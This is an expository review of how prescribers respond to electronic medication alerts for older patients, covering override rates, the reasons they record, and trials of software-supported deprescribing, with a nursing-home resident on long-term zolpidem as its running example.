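Researchers rely on the record system's log, which lists each alert, the prescriber's response and sometimes a reason. The log doesn't include what prescribers would have done without the alert, because in ordinary practice nobody asks them. In most of the systems studied, prescribers override most medication alerts. Reviewers who read the charts often agree with them, but the recorded reasons are usually too brief to establish whether an override was justified.

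### What happens when an alert fires

Some alerts interrupt the prescriber and others just appear beside the order. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examines a record system in Boston with three levels of drug interaction alert. For a life-threatening combination, the prescriber had to discontinue the interacting drug before going on. For a combination likely to cause serious injury, she had to cancel the order or choose a reason for overriding the alert. Less serious warnings did not interrupt her.

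*Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Sedative-Hypnotic Prescribing in Older Adults* examines an alert that would apply to the resident's sleeping pill. At Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, it appears when a prescriber signs an order for a benzodiazepine or another sedative, such as zolpidem, for a patient aged 65 or over. It stays silent if the record contains a diagnosis of anxiety, seizures or alcohol withdrawal, or if the patient received palliative measures in the past week. The log records one of three responses:

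- **follow**: the prescriber accepts the recommendation;
- **override**: she goes ahead and selects a reason, types a comment or does both;
- **ignore**: she closes the alert without doing either.

A prescriber who closes the alert and signs the order has also in effect overridden it, but without recording a reason. After any response, the prescriber does not see the alert again for that patient for 24 hours.

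These categories fit a new prescription better than an old one. To taper the resident's zolpidem, the prescriber has to order it at a lower dose, which would set off the alert again. If she gave tapering as the reason, the log would count the order as an override. This seems to have happened in Los Angeles, where five of the comments on overridden hospital alerts mentioned a significant cut in the patient's home dose.

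### How often prescribers follow alerts

The Los Angeles researchers counted every response to the sedative alert in 2019:

| Response | Outpatient alerts | Inpatient alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 120 (1%) | 130 (3%) |
| Overridden with a reason or comment | 5,503 (38%) | 1,804 (37%) |
| Ignored | 8,911 (61%) | 2,900 (60%) |
| Total | 14,534 | 4,834 |

(The study's abstract says that prescribers ignored 68% of the outpatient alerts, but its own counts give 61%.)

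The true effect of the alert could be larger than 1% or 3%, because the researchers could not see whether a prescriber closed the alert and then changed the order. They also had no data on the patients, so they could not judge whether any response was right.

Of the 563 prescribers who set off the outpatient alert, 56 accounted for 59% of the alerts that were not followed. They may prescribe sedatives too freely or just see more patients with insomnia. The study also identifies 13 "highly responsive" outpatient clinicians who followed the alert at least half the time, and suggests interviewing them to learn how they manage it. But none of them received more than three alerts all year, and together they followed about 12, which is too few to show that they differ from their colleagues.

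Alagiakrishnan and colleagues report that clinicians using the Edmonton system, which combined Beers-based alerts with kidney estimates, acknowledged about 25% of alerts without changing a medicine and checked the evidence for about 15%. The paper does not report how many alerts led to a change in treatment, so the system may not have done as well as the 25% figure suggests. Clinicians did not necessarily follow the other 75%, because the 4,067 alerts counted included warnings about kidney function and messages in the chart that required no response.

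The users also differed. Eight clinicians in Edmonton volunteered and helped to design the alerts through repeated trials on virtual patients, whereas the Los Angeles alert reached hundreds of prescribers who had not helped to design it. The closest Los Angeles equivalent to Edmonton's 25% is the 37% or 38% of alerts that prescribers overrode with a reason, but those figures leave out prescribers who closed the alert without giving one.

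The definition of an override can change the rate within a single hospital. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The log classed 182 of them as not overridden because the doctor had changed the order. The researchers read the charts and found that many of these doctors had reissued the same prescription within 48 hours. Counting those cases brought the override rate to 92.9%. An earlier study by the same group reported 61.9% from the log alone. However, the hospital had changed its drug database between the studies, and the newer study deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode.

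Override rates also depend on the type of alert. *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics* (Slight, Nanji and colleagues) found that prescribers in Boston overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts over three years. They overrode only 29.8% of warnings about duplicate drugs, but 79.0% of recommendations to substitute a drug because of the patient's age and 78.0% of those based on kidney function. The resident's alerts are of the types with high rates. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) found that prescribers on three cardiology wards in England overrode 69% of 199 alerts. Researchers observed these overrides in person, so high rates are not just a product of how logs classify responses.

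### A high override rate has more than one explanation

In an invented example, three nursing homes each receive 100 alerts, and prescribers in each home override 90 of them. A relevant alert here is one that should have changed the treatment.

| | Home A | Home B | Home C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts followed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Relevant alerts overridden | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Irrelevant alerts overridden | 90 | 10 | 60 |
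| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The prescribers in Home A made no mistakes, and the home needs better rules. Home B has good rules, but its prescribers disregarded 80 warnings that they should have acted on. Home C has both problems. The override rate cannot distinguish the three, because it mixes separate quantities:

override rate = p × m + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of alerts that are relevant, m is the share of relevant alerts that prescribers override, and c is the share of irrelevant alerts that they override. A hospital wants m to be low and c to be high.

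Park and colleagues judged both the alerts and the responses, so the formula can be applied to their data. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant (p is about 0.073). Doctors overrode 15 of those 28 (m = 0.54) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (c = 0.96), so the formula gives an override rate of 0.93. The Seoul department therefore resembles Home C, with far more irrelevant alerts. About 96% of the overrides were correct, but the doctors still overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

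People in the field call this pattern alert fatigue. Prescribers who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to the important ones. At the Seoul rate, about two of an off-site prescriber's thirty alerts would deserve action. If she overrode all thirty unread, she would be right about 28 times, and the log would look the same as if she had considered each alert carefully before overriding it.

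Fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. Three quarters of the outpatient prescribers in Los Angeles overrode the sedative alert fewer than 26 times in the year, or less than once a fortnight, and hardly anyone followed it. They also saw other alerts, so they may have been tired of alerts in general. But they may have considered this one and disagreed, or agreed but had no time to start a difficult conversation about sleeping pills.

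There is little data from nursing homes on why prescribers override recommendations. *Proactive Geriatric Medication Management and Deprescribing Efforts in Swiss Nursing Home Residents* reports that Beers-based alerts affected more than half of the residents but were of limited clinical relevance. The paper recommends treating such software as a screening tool that catches most problems but also flags much that isn't a problem. Such a tool suits a pharmacist who reviews a list once a month much better than a doctor trying to sign an order.

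### How reviewers decide whether an override was appropriate

These studies define an "appropriate" override differently. Slight, Seger and colleagues judged mainly by the drugs involved. A physician and a pharmacist consulted several drug databases and classed an override as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of a serious harm on their list, such as bleeding or a sharp fall in blood pressure. They judged 338 of 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. This percentage can't be generalized to all prescribers because the sample came from the 62 with the highest override rates.

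Other researchers review patients' charts to judge whether overrides were appropriate. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), two reviewers applied criteria written in advance, and a physician settled any remaining disagreement. Overriding a kidney-dose alert was inappropriate, for example, if the patient had poor kidney function and the prescriber had not adjusted the dose. The paper also cites an earlier study in which prescribers overrode 53% of alerts and reviewers judged 53% of those overrides appropriate.

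Reviewers do not always agree. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The reviewers in the "inaccurate warning" study reached a high kappa of 0.87. In Seoul, kappa was only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded well. The Seoul researchers settled differences by discussion, but another panel might well have filled in the table differently.

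Any panel would find the resident's case hard to judge. A reviewer who considered only the drug and the falls would call continued zolpidem inappropriate. A reviewer who also found a note about a failed taper might call it appropriate. If the prescriber had tried a taper but not recorded it, the reviewer would not know.

### What prescribers record

Most systems offer prescribers a menu of reasons for an override. The Los Angeles menu lists failure of non-drug and first-line treatment, severe anxiety disorder, certain sleep disorders, withdrawal, end-of-life care, anaesthesia for a procedure, and "other". It has no entry for patients who, like the resident, already take the drug every night, although this situation is very common. Prescribers chose "other" for 32% of outpatient overrides and 59% of inpatient ones. In 179 inpatient comments, they wrote only that the patient was already taking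 the medicine at home, while in five they mentioned a plan to taper or a referral to the addiction team. In outpatient comments, the most common theme was anxiety about a particular event, such as a scan.

In the Boston primary care clinics, the most common reason for overriding an interaction alert was "will monitor as recommended" (47.9%). To check whether prescribers did monitor, Slight, Seger and colleagues reviewed the charts for the overrides they had judged appropriate. They looked, for example, for a digoxin level within two weeks or a lithium level within twelve weeks.

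| Recorded reason | Overrides checked | Chart bore it out |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |

Prescribers could have ordered the test on the screen at that moment, so forgetting later does not fully explain the low figure for monitoring. Some probably chose the entry because it was the easiest way past the alert.

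The figure for tolerance looks better partly because the test was easy to pass. The researchers accepted a claim of tolerance after five half-lives of the newer drug, a half-life being the time the body takes to clear half of a dose. Zolpidem has a half-life of a few hours, so the resident met this standard within a day or so. She has since fallen twice. A prescriber who chose this reason for her would be treating four years of use as evidence of safety, even though the falls are the reason for the alert.

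Prescribers who leave the explanation field blank may still have had a reason for the override. In the same Boston sample, prescribers chose "other" without explanation for 80 overrides, but the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them.

Prescribers also decline to change a medicine because they consider it another clinician's responsibility. Some of the Edmonton doctors wanted to leave a drug to whoever was managing the related illness. In Boston, six of the 18 typed explanations said that another clinician had recommended the drug. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, about an alert on blood pressure in kidney disease, lists deferral to another physician as a common theme in users' comments. Deferring can be sound, since the other doctor may know why the patient needs the drug. It also explains how a resident can take a sleeping pill meant for short-term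 use for four years while each prescriber assumes that a colleague has considered it. The entry should name the colleague and be sent to them as a question, because otherwise the next alert will produce the same answer.

Patient preference is harder to find in the logs. The Edmonton menu included "patient priority", but the Los Angeles menu had nothing similar. In the kidney disease study, users chose "will discuss with patient" for 14.4% of the alerts. That entry records an intention, so a later reader would not know whether the conversation took place or what the patient wanted.

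### Reasons in the prescriber's own words

The most detailed study of free text is *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, published in 2022. It analyses 560 reasons that primary care clinicians in Chicago typed during three pilot projects in 2019. Of these, 191 concerned high-risk polypharmacy in older adults. The polypharmacy alerts appeared when a clinician started or renewed a medicine, and drew on the Beers Criteria, STOPP and a US national plan on adverse drug events.

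The clinicians mostly recorded a diagnosis or symptom, context for the decision, or a discussion with the patient. For the polypharmacy alerts, they often cited anxiety, depression, pain or insomnia, and often noted that the patient had taken the drug for a long time. Entries averaged 29 characters, about the length of "benefits outweigh the risks", and some were as short as "anxiety" or "discussed". One clinician wrote "covering for Dr. X". Another explained that they discussed the risks at every visit, aiming to stop the drug, but that the patient was very reluctant.

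Three physicians rated each entry for clinical appropriateness on a scale of 1 to 9, then discussed and re-rated 70% of them because their scores differed. They placed 65% in the uncertain range. They saw only the typed text and not the rest of the visit notes, so this result is a criticism of the entries and doesn't show that the decisions were poor.

The entry "Insomnia" only repeats what zolpidem is for. If the prescriber had asked the nurses and the resident, she might have written a better one: "Slept two hours a night when we halved the dose in March. Both falls were after lunch. She wants to continue. Review in eight weeks." Another doctor could check every statement in this entry, and it is about 130 characters long, well below the longest entry in Chicago (224).

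### Making the reason visible

The Chicago pilots used a method called accountable justification. A prescriber who overrides an alert must type a reason, and she sees a notice that other clinicians will see it in the patient's record. If she leaves the field blank, the record shows that she gave no justification, but nothing appears if she cancels the order. The extra step slows her down a little, but the method relies mainly on concern for reputation, since few doctors want colleagues to read a weak excuse under their name.

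Researchers first developed this kind of alert for antibiotics. In the pilot trial reported in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the alert appeared when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, and it summarised the guideline for that diagnosis. The guidelines exempted patients with illnesses such as heart failure or chronic lung disease, so the alert did not appear for them.

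Meeker and colleagues then tested the method in a larger trial with 248 clinicians in 47 US practices (JAMA, 2016). They measured how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that did not require them. Over 18 months, the rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with accountable justification and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, a difference of about 7 percentage points between the two reductions. Linder and colleagues followed up in the year after the trial, when the alerts were gone (JAMA, 2017). The rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the accountable justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. Apparently, the clinicians had been responding to the alert and had not permanently changed their habits.

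Researchers have since extended the method to opioids, unnecessary tests in older people and polypharmacy. The Chicago analysis describes what clinicians wrote but does not measure whether they prescribed less. In it, clinicians typed a reason for 76% of the opioid alerts but only 42% of the polypharmacy alerts. For the rest, they accepted the default statement or cancelled the order. Perhaps clinicians are less embarrassed by a note that nobody justified a sleeping pill than by one about an opioid.

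Using the method for long-term medicines rather than antibiotics can also be dangerous. Cancelling an unnecessary antibiotic usually solves the problem, but a doctor who cancels the renewal of the resident's zolpidem to avoid typing a reason stops the drug overnight after four years. The Los Angeles paper warns that abruptly withdrawing a benzodiazepine, a related sedative, can cause severe symptoms or even death. An alert about a long-term sedative should therefore offer a taper as a third choice and ask for a reason only if the prescriber wants to continue at the full dose.

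The burden on prescribers is real but poorly measured. The Chicago researchers point out that none of the clinicians complained to the technical help desk, but this is weak evidence that the burden is small, since busy doctors rarely report an annoyance. Clinicians in Edmonton estimated that it took them a few minutes to decide on a medication change and justify it. At two minutes each, thirty alerts would take an hour. It makes sense to require reasons only for a few well-tested rules. A hospital that required them in a system like Seoul's would mostly be asking doctors to explain why they had ignored bad advice. Some Edmonton doctors also worried that a record of their overrides might turn up in a legal case.

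Designers have alternatives to requiring a reason for an override. For example, Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications* reports a JAMA trial in which prompts increased deprescribing by asking doctors to discuss the risks at one visit and reminding them later.

### Using the reasons to correct the rules

Recorded reasons can help the people who maintain the rules as well as the next prescriber. In the "inaccurate warning" study, the reviewers judged 61 of 93 overrides with that label appropriate, and many pointed to a specific fault. One patient had a recorded allergy to heparin, and the software had stored the salt water in which heparin is supplied as part of the allergy, so it warned against another salt solution. Another patient's reaction to seafood was recorded as an iodine allergy and set off a warning about amiodarone, which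 contains iodine.

The comments in Los Angeles suggest similar changes. The sedative alert also fired for diphenhydramine, an antihistamine that doctors often give for allergic reactions, and some doctors complained about this in the comment box. The researchers propose separate alerts for benzodiazepines and other sedatives, and different advice for a single dose before a scan and for long-term use. Alerts can also fire at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a patient's home medicines that fires if the physician begins the task before the pharmacist has finished. If the nursing home's prescribers kept typing "tapering" when they overrode the zolpidem alert, the alert's supplier could stop it from firing on orders for a lower dose.

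Deleting every alert that prescribers called inaccurate would do harm. All 15 of the interaction alerts with that label were accurate, and most concerned combinations that can disturb the heart rhythm. The team has to read a sample of charts before it changes a rule, and someone has to pay a pharmacist to do it. Prescribers used the label for only 1% of 26,501 overrides, and only 22 of the 493 prescribers who overrode an alert ever used it. Even when a fault is correctly identified, that may not get it corrected. Of the 40 allergy overrides that the reviewers accepted, only one led anybody to correct the allergy record, so the other patients could expect the same false warning again.

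Rules that suppress alerts for certain diagnoses create another problem. The Chicago researchers expect clinicians to learn that entering the right diagnosis prevents an alert. If the diagnosis is true, this helpfully makes the record more complete. But in Los Angeles, adding "anxiety" to a patient's chart would permanently turn off the sedative alert for every prescriber, whether or not the patient was anxious or the drug was safe. A maintenance team could look for diagnoses entered to avoid the alert by checking whether new anxiety diagnoses tend to appear on the day of a sedative order.

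Override records also can't help with alerts that wrongly fail to appear, so a hospital still has to monitor how often each rule fires.

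## Whether recommendations change treatment and outcomes for older patients

Trials show that software advice can get doctors to stop more of an older patient's medicines. No large trial has clearly shown that this advice reduces falls, drug-related hospital admissions or deaths. Stopping these medicines may help less than geriatricians expect. But much of the advice never leads to a lasting change in treatment, so any realistic benefit would be small, and most of the trials had too few patients to detect it.

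### From advice to benefit

A recommendation to taper the resident's zolpidem helps her only if several things happen. The software has to issue it, and the prescriber has to read it and agree. Someone then has to carry it out by ordering the lower dose and telling the night staff. The change has to last, even if she goes into hospital and a doctor there considers restarting the drug. Finally, stopping has to prevent some harm, such as a fall that the zolpidem would have caused.

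Suppose 100 residents take zolpidem every night and half of them would fall in the next year. The figures are invented:

- the software issues advice for all 100;
- prescribers read it for 80;
- they accept it for 48;
- someone carries it out for 36;
- 24 stay off the drug for the year.

If stopping the drug cuts a person's risk of falling from 50% to 40%, those 24 changes prevent 2.4 residents from falling. The number who fall drops from 50 to 47.6, or about 5%, even though stopping the drug cuts each person's risk by a fifth. If prescribers would have stopped the drug for ten of the 24 without any advice, the software accounts for only 1.4 of the 2.4.

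Treatment can also change in ways that the log of responses to an alert doesn't record. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, prescribers accepted only 11.1% of alerts that suggested a safer alternative to a Beers drug. Yet potentially inappropriate prescriptions for older outpatients fell from 13.5 to 12.8 per 100 after the alerts began, and to 10.4 after the hospital moved the alerts to a new record system, according to *Reducing Inappropriate Outpatient Medication Prescribing in Older Adults*. Some prescribers may have learned to avoid the drugs before an alert could appear. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the larger drop came with the new record system, so the alerts may not have caused the decline.

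### Four large trials

Four trials tested software that reviews all of an older person's medicines. Two of them, SENATOR and OPERAM, gave hospital doctors advice based on STOPP/START. *The effect of SENATOR* is the protocol for the first, and *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021) reports the second. *The MedSafer Study* (McDonald, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested a hospital tool that lists medicines to consider stopping. The fourth trial, PRIMA-eDS, took place in general practice.

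| Trial | Patients | Change in treatment | Main outcome (with advice v without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENATOR | 1,537 in six European hospitals | Doctors carried out about 15% of the advice | Adverse drug reaction within 14 days: 24.5% v 24.8% |
| OPERAM | 2,008 in four European hospitals | 62% of patients with any advice had at least one item carried out | Drug-related admission within a year: 21.9% v 22.4% |
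| MedSafer | 5,698 in 11 Canadian hospitals | At least one flagged medicine stopped: 55.4% v 29.8% | Adverse drug event within 30 days of discharge: 4.9% v 5.0% |
| PRIMA-eDS | 3,904 in general practices | Fewer medicines prescribed | Unplanned admission or death within two years: 44.6% v 48.4% |

None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant.

### Why hospital doctors did not act

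In SENATOR, the software produced one report for each patient soon after admission, and researchers placed it in the medical record. Doctors were not required to follow its advice and mostly ignored it. In later interviews, doctors and researchers at the six hospitals said this was because much of the advice had little relevance to seriously ill patients and the reports arrived when doctors were busy. From the same interviews, McDonald and colleagues also cite a reluctance to take sole responsibility for an older person's medicines.

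Some of these reasons are sound. If the resident were in hospital with pneumonia, a report on her second day might correctly advise against zolpidem. A lung specialist could reasonably continue the drug, because withdrawal might make her feel worse while she was ill and she would return to the nursing home long before a taper was finished. But the software would not repeat the recommendation.

In OPERAM, a research doctor and a pharmacist reviewed the software's output together. They discussed their recommendations with the ward doctor and the patient, and wrote to the general practitioner about anything still to be done. This took an average of 97 minutes per patient. The researchers randomised hospital doctors instead of patients, so that a doctor who had learned from the advice would not apply it to patients in the comparison group.

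Doctors followed some types of advice more often than others. Two months later, they had carried out 65% of the recommendations to stop a duplicate drug, but only 39% of those about benzodiazepines taken for four weeks or more, the closest match to the resident's zolpidem. They had added a laxative for only 15% of the patients on opioids who should have had one.

Blum and colleagues report that some patients wanted to talk to their general practitioner first. By the time of that appointment, a new illness might have become more urgent, and the general practitioner had only a written report. Blum and colleagues also suspect that doctors hesitated to add drugs to a long list. *Hospital physicians’ and older patients’ agreement with individualised STOPP/START-based medication optimisation recommendations* reports that only the Dutch site systematically recorded why doctors and patients disagreed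 with the advice, so evidence on the reasons is limited.

O'Mahony and colleagues compare the 62% of OPERAM patients who had at least one change with the 15% of individual recommendations that were carried out in SENATOR. They conclude that trained doctors or pharmacists need to explain the software's advice to prescribers. The gap is smaller than it looks because the two percentages measure different things. Doctors in OPERAM carried out an average of 1.16 of the 2.75 recommendations per patient, or about 42%.

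Even the 42% includes changes that would have happened anyway. After two months, 41.8% of the patients whose doctors received advice were overusing medicines, compared with 42.1% of the others, and patients in both groups took about 11 long-term medicines. Blum and colleagues conclude that the intervention reduced inappropriate prescribing, but these figures show no reduction compared with usual care. Doctors in the comparison group may have stopped mostly the same drugs, or other doctors may have added new ones.

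OPERAM had enough patients to detect a 30% reduction in drug-related admissions, which was probably more than the advice could achieve. Only 41% of these admissions were potentially related to inappropriate prescribing, which the researchers defined as preventable. If following all the advice would have prevented every one of those, and doctors followed 42% of it, the largest possible reduction would be roughly 17% (0.41 × 0.42). The estimated reduction was 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 23% reduction to a 17% increase, so the trial can't rule out the largest realistic benefit.

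Smaller trials with more personal contact have had better results. O'Mahony and colleagues highlight an earlier single-hospital trial in which a doctor explained the STOPP/START advice to the ward team face to face. The team followed more than 80% of the advice, and patients had fewer adverse drug reactions. Blum and colleagues cite a Danish trial of 1,499 hospital patients that added interviews with the patients and follow-up calls to their outpatient clinicians. Readmissions for any cause within 180 days fell by about a quarter, and drug-related readmissions by a fifth, though the drop in drug-related readmissions could be due to chance.

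### More medicines stopped, same rate of harm

MedSafer's reports were easier to act on. They sorted medicines into high risk, intermediate risk and little added value, and included tapering instructions where necessary. The ward team received the report within three working days of admission. At discharge, the patient's pharmacy and usual doctor received a copy, and patients received leaflets about drugs such as sleeping pills. The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which three groups of hospitals switched from usual care to the reports at staggered times chosen at random.

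Among patients with a flagged sedative, the share who had it stopped or tapered rose from 20% to 40%. Thirty days after discharge, 93% of the deprescribed medicines were still stopped. The advice changed treatment in this trial, but the rate of adverse drug events stayed the same.

McDonald and colleagues had expected about 15% of patients to have an adverse drug event, but only 5% did, so the trial was too small to detect a modest improvement. Thirty days is also a short time to benefit from stopping a long-term drug. The medicines that caused harm were often not the ones the reports flagged most. Common causes were anticoagulants, diuretics, opioids and prednisone, while the reports most often flagged stomach-acid reducers, sedatives, gabapentin-type drugs and diabetes treatments.

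The headline figure of 55.4% includes every patient who stopped at least one flagged medicine. One of the most successful recommendations was to stop docusate, a stool softener that doesn't work. Patients are better off without it, but stopping it won't prevent a fall or a bleed.

The trial's safety results are fairly reassuring. The reports did not increase harm from withdrawing medicines, though the researchers attributed one case of fluid overload to a MedSafer recommendation. Falls were less common with the reports (odds ratio 0.76), but the confidence interval (0.57 to 1.05) just includes no effect.

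### General practice and nursing homes

*Polypharmacy in chronic diseases* describes how the PRIMA-eDS tool checked whether each medicine had an indication and compared the prescriptions with guidelines, a European list of inappropriate medicines, and databases of interactions and side effects. According to *Reduction of inappropriate medication in older populations by electronic decision support*, the general practitioner or an assistant first had to type in the patient's medicines, diagnoses, symptoms, blood results, weight and frailty score. Entering all this for each patient would be hard to keep up in a practice with hundreds of older patients.

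Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that the patients received fewer medicines, with no difference in falls, symptoms or quality of life. The 3.8 percentage point difference in admissions and deaths would be important if it were real. It became statistically significant in an analysis limited to patients and practices that had followed the trial's protocol (odds ratio 0.82). This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because practices that manage to use a demanding tool properly may also care for their patients better in other ways.

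Few patients in the hospital trials were like the resident. Only 5% of OPERAM's patients had dementia, and about 6% of MedSafer's came from long-term care. *Electronic Decision Support for Deprescribing in Older Adults Living in Long-Term Care* (McDonald, Estey and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial of MedSafer, also stepped-wedge, in five nursing homes in New Brunswick, Canada. Staff used the MedSafer reports during routine medication reviews. Residents were significantly more likely to have a potentially inappropriate medicine deprescribed, according to Consultant360.

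But Drug Topics (2025) reports that falls were statistically higher in the intervention group. In a stepped-wedge trial, the intervention always comes after usual care, so a change over time, such as residents growing frailer or staff recording falls more carefully, can look like an effect of the software. Stopping sedatives could also have caused some of the falls if residents slept badly and got up more often at night. A home that tapers the resident's zolpidem should count her falls and check how she sleeps after every reduction, because a lower dose may not make her safer straight away.

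A larger trial aimed directly at sedating medicines did not prevent falls either. ConsultantLive's *deprescribing intervention ineffective at preventing falls among older adults* describes the 2024 trial, in which Phelan and colleagues tried to reduce older people's use of drugs that act on the brain. Among patients taking a benzodiazepine or an opioid, 1% in the intervention group and 0.4% in usual care had serious withdrawal events. In each group, 7% of patients died. A US government review, AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, also found that deprescribing programmes had conflicting or non-significant clinical results, though few withdrawal events.

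Zolpidem is still a poor choice for someone who has fallen twice. The trial results don't contradict this, because they estimate the average effect of a programme on everyone offered it, including the many patients who never changed their medicines.

### Prompts about sedatives in primary care

The most encouraging recent evidence on prescribing comes from a trial published in JAMA, *Impact of behavioral science-based electronic health record tools on deprescribing* (Lauffenburger, 2026). Lauffenburger's team randomised 201 primary care physicians in the Massachusetts General Hospital system. Their 1,146 patients were 65 or older. In the previous 180 days, each had received at least 90 pills of a benzodiazepine or similar sedative, or two anticholinergic drugs, which can cause confusion and falls.

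In the precommitment group, one alert prompted the physician to discuss the drug's risks, and another at the next visit encouraged deprescribing. In the "boostering" group, the first alert encouraged deprescribing, and the physician could opt for a reminder four weeks later. The alerts came with tapering schedules, patient instructions and advice on insomnia. Over about ten months, physicians giving usual care deprescribed for 26.8% of their patients, compared with 36.8% for physicians who received the precommitment alerts and 34.3% for those who received the boostering ones.

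The trial counted a patient as deprescribed if the physician stopped a drug, ordered a taper or wrote no further prescription. Nearly all the improvement came from physicians stopping a drug outright, and they ordered a taper for only nine patients in the whole trial. The total number of pills and the total sedative dose did not change significantly. Lauffenburger suggests that patients may have switched to other drugs, or that the estimates were too imprecise to show a change.

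Only 73 patients took the resident's type of drug, zolpidem or a similar sleeping pill. Physicians deprescribed it for 11 of 37 patients in the precommitment group and 8 of 22 in usual care, so the trial can't establish whether the prompts work for these drugs.

The safety data are too limited to support the claim by Hebrew SeniorLife, where co-author Dae Hyun Kim is a researcher, that the prompts are a safe way to reduce these medicines. The Los Angeles Times' *EHR Behavioral Prompts Increase Medication Deprescribing in Older Adults* reports that the researchers received no notice of serious adverse events through the formal channels. But chart reviews found that 1.8% of usual-care patients, 1.4% of the precommitment group and 3.9% of the boostering group had died. Deaths are serious adverse events, so the formal channels must have missed some.

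The 3.9% death rate corresponds to about 14 deaths, compared with about seven in usual care, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Deprescribing is also unlikely to have caused it, because the precommitment group had the most deprescribing and the lowest death rate. However, the trial's main outcomes did not include a systematic count of falls, withdrawal symptoms or sleepless nights, the harms a prescriber would worry about when tapering zolpidem.

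### What the trials say about explanation

Almost all of these trials compared a package of measures with usual care. MedSafer's package included reasons, priorities, tapering instructions, leaflets and letters to other clinicians. Its success might be due to any of them, or simply to raising the subject. The experiments with written cases and simulated patients isolated the effect of an explanation, but they did not follow anyone's treatment.

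The contrast between OPERAM and SENATOR seems to favour explanation, but other differences between the trials could also account for it. People explained the advice in OPERAM, whereas SENATOR relied on a written report. OPERAM's doctor and pharmacist also filtered out unsuitable recommendations, asked patients what they wanted and did much of the work for the ward team. Ward doctors may have acted because a colleague advised them in person, or because the advice was better, rather than because they had heard the reasons. The hospitals and patients also differed between the trials.

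The two active groups in the Massachusetts trial differed mainly in timing, not in the reasons shown, and their results were too similar to tell apart. An earlier trial by the same team came closer to testing the effect of content. It initially assigned eight physicians to each of 15 versions of an alert and 81 physicians to no alert. Some versions used simpler wording or presented the drug's risks differently, and others appeared at different times.

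The team then took the five most successful versions into a second stage. All five appeared when the physician opened the record at a visit, not when the physician ordered the drug. This makes sense because a physician who is renewing zolpidem has usually finished talking with the patient. One of the five had the simplified wording, but neither version that presented risks differently advanced. With only eight physicians per version, this is weak evidence that timing matters more than content. The comparison also doesn't test whether giving reasons helps at all, because changing how an alert presents a risk is different from leaving the risk out.

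Workload could matter as much as timing. General practitioners in PRIMA-eDS had to enter the data themselves, whereas research staff did this in OPERAM and MedSafer. An off-site prescriber might agree with an explanation for reducing zolpidem and still leave the dose unchanged, because tapering requires several new orders, a call to the nurses and a difficult conversation with the resident's family.

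### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would give every prescriber the same recommendations, at the same time and from the same rules, and vary only the reasons given for them. For example, half of the prescribers would see "Consider tapering zolpidem" with general text about sedatives. The other half would see the same recommendation with text of equal length that listed the resident's two falls, her four years on the drug, the rule that applied and the strength of its evidence. Researchers could also randomise half of each group to receive a call from a pharmacist, who would follow a script that added no new reasons. They could then compare the four groups to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of personal contact.

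The trial should randomise prescribers rather than residents, because a prescriber who has read the reasons for a recommendation about one resident will remember them when treating the next. A panel that doesn't know which version the prescriber saw should review the charts and decide which recommendations were right for the patient. The main results would be how often prescribers followed the right recommendations and rejected the wrong ones. The researchers should also record whether the prescriber read the advice, whether any change in treatment lasted six months, and how the resident slept.

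Such a trial could not realistically use falls as its main outcome. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of residents needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of residents with the outcome in each group. If reasons raised the share of residents whose prescribers followed a correct recommendation from 30% to 40%, the trial would need about 353 residents per group to detect the difference, or perhaps twice as many to allow for similarities between residents with the same prescriber. Suppose, as before, that stopping the drug lowers a resident's risk of falling from 50% to 40%. If 30% of a group came off the drug, 47% of the group would fall. If 40% came off it, 46% would fall. The trial would need about 39,000 residents per group to detect that difference.

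Testing whether tapering prevents falls would therefore require a separate trial that randomises residents to taper or continue. It would need far fewer people, because nearly everyone in one group would change treatment.

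## How a system's output differs from a prescriber's justified decision

Even if a trial proved that tapering zolpidem prevents falls on average, the prescriber would still have to decide whether to taper it for a particular resident. The software can recommend an option and perhaps explain how it reached that recommendation. To justify the decision, the prescriber also needs facts that may not be in the record, such as how the resident slept the last time someone lowered the dose and what the resident wants now.

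### What a justified decision contains

The General Medical Council regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Its *Deciding if it is safe to propose, prescribe or provide medicines* allows a doctor to prescribe only if she knows enough about the patient's health and is satisfied that the medicine serves the patient's needs. She should take a history, identify the likely cause of the problem and agree on a treatment with the patient. She also has to explain the likely benefits and harms, how long the treatment should last, what to do if the problem comes back, and how she will monitor the result.

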